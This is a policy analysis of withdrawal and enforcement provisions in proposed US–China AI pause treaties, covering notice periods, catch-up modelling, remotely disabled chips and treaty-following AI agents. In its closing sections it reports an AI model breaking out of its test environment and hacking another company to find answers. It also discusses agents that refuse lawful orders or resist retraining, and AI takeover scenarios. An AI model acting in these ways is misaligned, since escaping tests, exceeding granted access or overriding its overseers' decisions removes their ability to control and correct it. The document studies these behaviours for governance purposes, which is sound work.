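Finke recommends four months' notice, based on what the departing state needs. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the treaty that used to be far behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Finke wants a member to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the treaty at about the time the outsider switched on its data centre.

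The four-month figure matches Colossus, a data centre in Memphis. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* reports that construction took 122 days, when others had told the company to expect 24 months. The company saved time by converting a disused factory, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, which puts comparable projects at around 15 months. Bigger sites can take longer. Among the sites covered by Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though the one-year figure was a company's projection.

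Finke's choice of the fastest case is cautious, but the member would still have to spot the construction immediately. Researchers date these projects from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* explains that high-resolution images are sporadic and that weather can obscure the lower-resolution ones taken about every three days. A secretive government would not publish its permits. If the member noticed the site six weeks late, it would still be bound by the treaty for six weeks after the outsider was ready. The member would have some slack, because the outsider would then need time to train its system.

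Four months could be too long if the treaty's limit were low. Finke assumes a limit close to what one American data centre contributes to a leading training run. The MIRI draft sets a far lower limit of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would reach it in about a month and would cost roughly $30 million at 2025 prices. An outsider could probably install that many in an existing building within weeks.

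Scher and colleagues chose twelve months for a different purpose, which is to give a departing state time to remove or disable its computing hardware under inspection, as their draft requires. They call a year "ample time" for this. They also don't want to let a member leave quickly to race an outsider, because they plan to stop outsiders by denying them chips.

The choice between four and twelve months' notice depends on whether negotiators worry more about outsiders or about departing members. Finke concedes that the case for four months assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth. Good worldwide monitoring would give members earlier warning, so they could accept a longer notice period.

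A three-month notice period, as in several older arms-control treaties, looks too short to protect the remaining members of an AI agreement. After finishing its Colossus supercomputer, xAI doubled it to 200,000 chips in 92 days. Miotti's draft does not limit hardware, so a departing state could carry out the same expansion while it waited to leave.

### Why a fixed lead buys less time as a pause goes on

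The warning that other states get also depends on how quickly the departing state can advance once it is free to resume work. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a way to estimate this by modeling a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower's catch-up time is how long it would need, after resuming development, to reach the capability of a leader that is still pausing.

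During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but go on adding computing power, which they use for customers and safety research. In the main example, computing power doubles every six months:

K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6)

Here K₀ is the computing power at the start and K(t) is the amount after t months. After two years, each country has sixteen times as much as when the pause began. This rate is close to a recent trend. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A whole country's capacity might grow at a different rate.

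Gan assumes that four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every twelve months. If the follower resumes work, its capability F_B grows at this rate:

dF_B/dt = a × 2^(t/12) × p(F_B) + δ × (F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research. Its starting speed is a, and p(F_B) measures how much the follower's existing AI helps with research. The second term is what the follower learns from the leader's more advanced work. The pause holds the leader's capability, F, fixed. Because δ is 0.106, learning from the leader closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month.

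At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader. This share falls as the gap closes, so the follower has to close the last part largely through its own research. A follower six months behind therefore needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic and expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

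The follower's own research gets faster the longer the pause lasts, because the follower has more computing power. If it resumes work a year into the pause, it needs only 8.61 months to catch up, and if it waits two years it needs 5.74, although the gap in capability has not changed. Inspectors who compared only the two countries' AI systems would not see that the danger had grown.

Gan took the initial twelve months from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, and chose the follower's research speed to fit. The twelve months is therefore an input to the model, and the model's result is how quickly that time shrinks.

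### How long the two governments would keep to a pause

Gan also asks how long a pause could last if either government could resume work in secret. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each government, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the government that breaks out, and an open race is worth 1.0 to each. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other government resumes development too, and both end up in the race.

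Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they discover it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating no longer pays when:

m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

As catch-up time shrinks, the parties need more monitoring to discover a breakout in time. Monitoring lowers each government's payoff by 27 times the monthly discovery rate, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from restraint compared with a race. The most monitoring they will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that rate, they need a catch-up time of at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9, after which at least one government would do better to refuse the agreement.

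In this model, monitoring can deter cheating even if inspectors fail to catch most breakouts in time. At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable would catch only 32 per cent of breakouts in time. A government unwilling to accept a 68 per cent chance of missing one would need much more monitoring.

The 18.9 months depends heavily on the inputs, as Gan's alternative cases show.

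| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, under inspection | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
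| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps because it makes continued restraint safer and so more valuable to both governments. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheating follower to catch up.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan describes the calibration as illustrative and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values the two governments place on survival and on control of AI. Several other inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, including 18 months for AI to advance from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts, and a 75 per cent chance of AI takeover if development runs at full speed. The group offered both figures "for the sake of example". When Gan replaces the game's mild risks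 with the much higher risks this scenario implies, cooperation holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious defeat. In the main example, a follower that broke out at the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule in month 36 and still be the first to build AI that outperforms top experts. The dates therefore matter only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because a country could use it to disable its rival's data centres.

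### What an honoured notice period would add

Gan models secret advances, not lawful withdrawal. The next calculation, which is not Gan's, uses the model's catch-up times to estimate how much warning a notice period would add.

Suppose the follower wants to leave twelve months into the pause. If it breaks out secretly, it draws level with the leader 8.61 months later. If it gives twelve months' notice and honours it, it resumes work at month 24. It then needs only 5.74 months to draw level, because its computing power has kept growing. Its rivals therefore have 12 + 5.74 = 17.74 months between the notice and the day it draws level. The table compares other notice periods, with the four-month row interpolated from Gan's figures.

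| Notice given at month 12 | Work resumes | Catch-up time from then | Total time for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, secret breakout | Month 12 | 8.61 months | 8.61 months, if they detect it at once |
| 4 months | Month 16 | About 7.6 months | About 11.6 months |
| 6 months | Month 18 | 7.10 months | 13.10 months |
| 12 months | Month 24 | 5.74 months | 17.74 months |

Twelve months' notice adds only 9.13 months to the rivals' time, because the departing state's growing computing power cancels out the rest. The same notice gives rivals less time later in the pause. About eight months' notice at the start would give them as much time as twelve months' notice a year later. A treaty meant to last many years might therefore need a notice period that lengthens over time.

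A leader that leaves has no one to catch up with, so the others need to know how soon its lead would become decisive. One of Gan's variants counts the lead as decisive once it equals the progress the leader could have made in its first twelve months of work at full speed, had it never paused. A leader that secretly resumed work at month 12 would reach that point in 7.02 months. If it instead gave a year's notice at month 12 and honoured it, it would start at month 24 and need 3.86 months, so the others would have 15.86 months from the notice.

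### If the departing state prepares in secret

These totals hold only if the departing state does no forbidden work before its notice expires. If the follower gives notice at month 12 and secretly resumes development the same day, it catches up at month 20.61, more than three months before it is legally free to start. If it secretly resumes six months before giving notice, it catches up at month 16.25, about four months after the notice.

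If the treaty allowed new data centres, the state could also prepare lawfully and finish its notice period with much more computing power than Gan's follower has. In the variant where the follower has as much research capacity as the leader but learns nothing from it, catching up takes 2.37 months starting from month 12 and 1.22 months starting from month 24. If the state honoured a year's notice, rivals would then have 13.22 months, nearly all of it from the notice. Honoured notice is worth most between countries this closely matched, because rivals would otherwise have very little time.

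How much a state could do in secret depends on how many chips it could hide. The AI Futures Project has proposed a long American and Chinese pause called Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent might still matter. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research goes no faster than it would with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power.

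However, a hidden stock of chips would not keep doubling every six months if inspectors tracked new chips as they left the factory. A secret programme limited to that stock would gain little from waiting, so its catch-up time would stay roughly constant. But a state that had served its notice could use all its declared data centres for research, including those it had built during the pause. Gan's falling catch-up times therefore fit a lawful withdrawal from a well-inspected treaty better than a secret breakout.

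### Why the others may have to give notice at once

The remaining parties have much less time to decide than the totals above suggest, because in a treaty with many members, each one must serve its own notice before resuming development.

If the follower gives twelve months' notice at month 12, it is free at month 24 and catches up at month 29.74. The leader has to be free before then, so it must give its own notice by month 17.74, which leaves it 5.74 months after the follower's notice to decide. With equally matched computing power, it would have only about five weeks. To keep its whole head start, it would have to give notice on the same day as the follower.

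A longer notice period makes this slightly worse. With a four-month notice period, the leader could wait about 7.6 months before giving its own notice, because the follower would resume work earlier in the pause, when it had less computing power. A longer period gives the remaining parties more time to negotiate and prepare only if they protect themselves by giving notice early.

If the main members all gave notice as a precaution, the treaty would be close to collapse even if they meant to revoke their notices later, and some of their governments might welcome the excuse to leave. Under the MIRI draft, a member that gave notice, even as a precaution, would also have to start dismantling its computing hardware.

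Negotiators could avoid this with a clause that let any remaining party leave on the same day as the first, if it gave notice before that day. The leader could then use the full twelve months to negotiate. The clause should apply only when a state with substantial computing power leaves. Otherwise, a minor member's departure could let the United States and China leave at short notice.

A party that discovers cheating has even less time. In Gan's model, cooperation holds only if the follower's catch-up time is at least the 6.89-month window plus any delay before the leader can respond. If the leader had to give four months' notice before restarting, the follower's catch-up time would have to be at least 10.89 months, which by interpolation is true only for about the first four months of the pause. With twelve months' notice, the required time would be 18.89 months, and cooperation would not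 hold even at the start. A treaty with a long notice period therefore needs a separate right to suspend it immediately for a material breach, and a quick way to settle whether a breach has occurred.

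## Disabling a departing state's computing power

The MIRI draft requires a departing state to dismantle its own data centres, but the state might refuse. Other researchers propose giving a rival, in advance, the means to disable them without the departing state's cooperation. The most detailed version is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over about a decade instead of a single year.

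During the deal, both countries would keep adding computing power and their companies would publish their research. The plan's supporters doubt that the deal would last. Astral Codex Ten cites the end of New START and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely survived two years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the plan's authors give the agreement roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant rate, that is about 6 per cent a year. The plan's authors therefore want both countries to return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal if it collapses.

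### Codes and foreign sites

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes two ways to disable a departing state's computing power. In the first, new American chips would work only while they kept receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. In the second, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese troops, and China would build its own in Canada.

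Kokotajlo recommends using both. A government might find a way around the codes, but it could not hide that its data centres were next door to its rival. Siting data centres abroad is also meant to make destroying them less bloody. If China had to fire missiles at data centres outside Washington, the attack could start a world war. The authors call the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

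Suppose that a new American president abandons the deal in 2033 and lets companies automate AI research. Logs from their research data centres appear on a public website as the work happens, so Chinese officials and rival companies notice almost at once. If the Americans stopped publishing the logs, that would also alert them. China protests and perhaps threatens tariffs. If it considers the danger grave enough, it stops sending the codes that the newer American chips need to work. It can also send troops into Mongolia to seize the data centres there, though Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips first. The United States then presumably does the same to China's chips in Canada.

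Each country would still have a reserve that its rival could not reach, equal to its computing power before the deal. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson gives the United States 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040, China 20 per cent and other countries 45 per cent. After mutual destruction, the shares would be 80, 8 and 12 per cent. Chinese companies would still keep what they had learned from years of published American research after the collapse.

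These devices would work the same way against a state that cheated and one that gave proper notice, but the devices themselves are legally very different. Withholding a code is much like ending any other benefit of membership, and a treaty could say that the duty to send codes to a party ends on the day its withdrawal takes effect. Sending troops into Mongolia would be a use of force on Mongolian territory unless Mongolia had agreed to it, so the codes would fit more easily into an exit clause.

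Similar switches, which Scher and colleagues mention as a stronger option, would also stop a government from leaving the MIRI treaty with its chips still working.

### Could the deal make a collapse more dangerous?

Davidson compares the computing power that would build up under Plan A to dry tinder stacked around a city to help its people control a fire. The extra chips would help with safety research if the deal held, but if it broke down, they would make an intelligence explosion much faster than it would have been without a deal.

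Forethought calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and a ten-thousandfold increase about 625 times. Gan's model assumes a weaker effect, in which research speed only doubles when computing power quadruples. The table applies both assumptions to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

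| Year the deal fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Duration on the AI Futures Project's estimate | Duration on Gan's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About 15 days | About 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours | Under 4 days |

The shortest of these times is hard to believe. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some research steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to give a result, more chips will not speed it up. But even five weeks would leave other governments very little time to respond.

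Banned algorithms would accumulate along with chips. Companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and the participating governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that withdrew could start using all the banned ones at once. More companies and countries would also become able to start an intelligence explosion.

The risk of collapse makes this worse. If the 48 per cent risk were spread evenly over the decade, the deal would have about an 18 per cent chance of failing in its first three years and a 30 per cent chance of failing in the next seven, when far more computing power would be at stake.

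How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could add little danger. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10 per cent, the deal could make the danger much greater.

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let algorithms improve slowly. If that deal failed, a departing state would have to spend months building data centres before it could take full advantage, which would give other governments some warning.

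Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with such a plan, but preferred his own for several reasons. He argued that governments can destroy chips but can't erase knowledge of an algorithm, and that existing safety methods are more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger versions of familiar ones. Some safety methods may also need ten times as much computing power, which a country that had kept building would have.

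Algorithms also leak more easily than chips, so Davidson's version would help secret projects more. But Davidson makes a strong case for limiting hardware first, since governments could always build more later but would be very reluctant to destroy thousands of data centres they had already built.

### Would the other side carry out the threat?

Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but in Plan A it would discourage the side that is supposed to enforce the deal. If the United States left, China could either disable the American chips and lose its own in retaliation, or keep its chips and join the race. The first choice would do immediate and certain damage to the Chinese economy, and Forethought adds that it would leave China with a smaller share of the world's computing power.

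Destroying the data centres would not be enough either. In the scenario, robots in the 2030s could quickly build new chip factories and fill new data centres. Davidson therefore expects that each side would also have to destroy the other's factories and robots, which would mean destroying most of its physical economy.

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous and considers this an advantage, because otherwise governments might destroy each other's chips over a trade dispute. He expects them to act only against something they fear more than economic ruin. He concedes that the threat could fail. In his example, a president who favours AI takes office after real progress on safety, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts but are not frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so the United States goes ahead.

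Kokotajlo argues that this would still be better than no deal, because the world would have gained several years for safety research. That is a fair comparison, but it means the device would be weakest against a very plausible kind of withdrawal, where a government leaves because it sincerely believes the danger has passed. Russia reacted to the American exit from the ABM Treaty in much the same way.

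The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises that began with the two governments interested in a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of them, the countries restricted computing power without publishing their research, a new administration later removed the limits, and AI systems took over. These exercises are weak evidence about how real governments would act, but the players treated a change of administration as an obvious way for the deal to end.

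A threat to withhold the codes that keep chips running could be more credible than a threat to send troops, because the chips stop working if the rival sends no new codes. A treaty could make the codes lapse automatically when a state left. But a leader who feared retaliation could still decide to send them, and a technical fault could shut down part of an economy. Davidson suggests the more extreme remedy of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without asking a human if they detect a violation. That would prevent leaders from hesitating, but also from stopping an attack made by mistake.

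A few days of deliberation might also be too long if an intelligence explosion took only two weeks. In that time, the departing state could copy its best AI systems to a safe place, secretly disable the switches or fly in troops to defend the data centres. Davidson proposes keeping American forces out of the whole region around Mongolia, and Chinese forces away from Canada. Kokotajlo argues that publishing research logs in real time would help with detection, but this would work only if the logs were not falsified and someone recognized a dangerous experiment among the harmless ones.

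### Destruction by mistake or for advantage

Vulnerable data centres could also tempt a government to strike first. Friedman contrasts them with nuclear submarines, which can survive an attack and so give their owners time to think. A false alarm might lead a government that feared losing its data centres within hours to use them for a forbidden project or to disable its rival's.

The alarm would be hard to interpret. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that *AI 2040: Plan A* has no equivalent of the radar stations that detect a missile launch, and that the warning would come from experts who often disagree. Chinese leaders might reasonably worry that an unstable American president would use the switch for some unrelated reason. The same paper suggests that China might itself trigger mutual destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips than the American one did.

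By Davidson's figures, however, mutual destruction would cut China's computing power from a little over half of America's to a tenth. Measured in chips alone, the United States would therefore have more to gain from triggering it. Whichever country would gain more, the heavy losses that Kokotajlo relies on would deter a government less if it expected its rival to lose more.

Plan A also says little about how the two governments would settle a dispute before it reached this point. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the work but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements normally replace this sort of bargaining and threatening with rules, and that governments would hesitate to accept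 such a large risk without those rules.

Kokotajlo replied to the essay that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. But he said that even bargaining case by case would improve on the present situation. The objection is still serious for a deal meant to last, since Bang-Jensen's findings suggest that procedures for settling disputes may help keep states in a treaty. Friedman would start with narrower obligations, outside arbitration and withdrawal periods, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility.

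### Why governments might refuse

Under the arrangement, each government would give its main rival the power to disable a growing part of its economy. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, while Friedman cites individual estimates of 3 to 15 per cent. Some people told the authors that the United States would never build its data centres in Mongolia. Others accepted building there but distrusted a hidden switch in every chip.

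The terms that would attract China might also put off the United States, because China would gain access to American research and time to catch up. Davidson worries that if the deal then collapsed and neither side destroyed anything, China would be in a much better position to win the race than it is now. Friedman thinks a deal that preserved the American lead would look to China like containment.

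The host countries would need persuading too. Kokotajlo expects some to volunteer, because they would gain money, access to AI and the power to shut down data centres on their territory. But a host could then threaten the two main parties with a shutdown during an unrelated dispute. The arrangement also becomes harder to make work as more countries catch up in AI. If Europe put some of its data centres within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach, the United States would have to rely on China to help stop a European project.

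Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about how to begin. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, recorded in August 2026, he says the United States should probably adopt serious regulation at home before it makes a deal with China. This would show China that the American government was willing to make real sacrifices. It would also make withdrawal less sudden, because the domestic law would remain in force.

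### Sabotage without a treaty

A government could threaten a rival's data centres without any agreement. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea from 2025, states would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to achieving it. They might secretly spoil a training run or, if that failed, attack the data centre. The idea's supporters believe the great powers are already approaching this situation.

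Such a threat would remain after a state left a treaty, and it would also apply to countries that had never joined one. But the attacker would have no inspectors or published logs with which to check what the rival was building. It would also have to strike the rival's own territory, a danger that Plan A's foreign sites are meant to reduce. The legal objections to force under the MIRI draft would apply here too, and the target would not have consented in advance.

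Supporters of deterrence by sabotage recommend putting data centres far from cities, making their work more transparent, and telling rivals clearly what would provoke each level of response. States would need to cooperate on all of these, so stable deterrence might require some of the agreements it was supposed to replace. In practice, governments may fall back on sabotage if a treaty's switches fail.

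### AI agents that follow a treaty

Governments could also try to build a treaty's limits into AI agents. A treaty-following agent would refuse tasks that would break its state's treaty obligations, such as writing code for a forbidden training run. Whether it still refused them after the state withdrew would depend on what its developers had trained it to follow.

An AI agent that followed the treaty only while its state was a party would refuse to help with prohibited work until the notice period ended, and then start helping. Its refusal would still make secret work during the notice period harder. If the agent instead followed the treaty's limits whether or not its state was still a party, it would keep refusing after the exit, and so would work like a survival clause inside the state's own computers.

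The first kind of agent would have trouble with disputed exits, such as the American suspension of the INF Treaty. If it accepted its government's legal opinion, the treaty would immediately stop constraining it. It might refuse a lawful order if it made its own judgment instead, and few governments would knowingly buy an agent that could do that.

The second kind would bind a state only while the state could not retrain or replace it. To prevent retraining or replacement, other countries would have to keep inspecting the agents after the withdrawal, or control the chips the agents ran on. Developers also cannot yet make agents follow rules reliably. 80,000 Hours describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, while looking for the answers.

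Astral Codex Ten explains that under Plan A, governments would give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and over threats such as the breakdown of the deal. This would happen around 2040, once researchers were very sure that the systems were safe. Human leaders would still run ordinary policy, but a president who wanted to leave the deal might need an AI system's consent.
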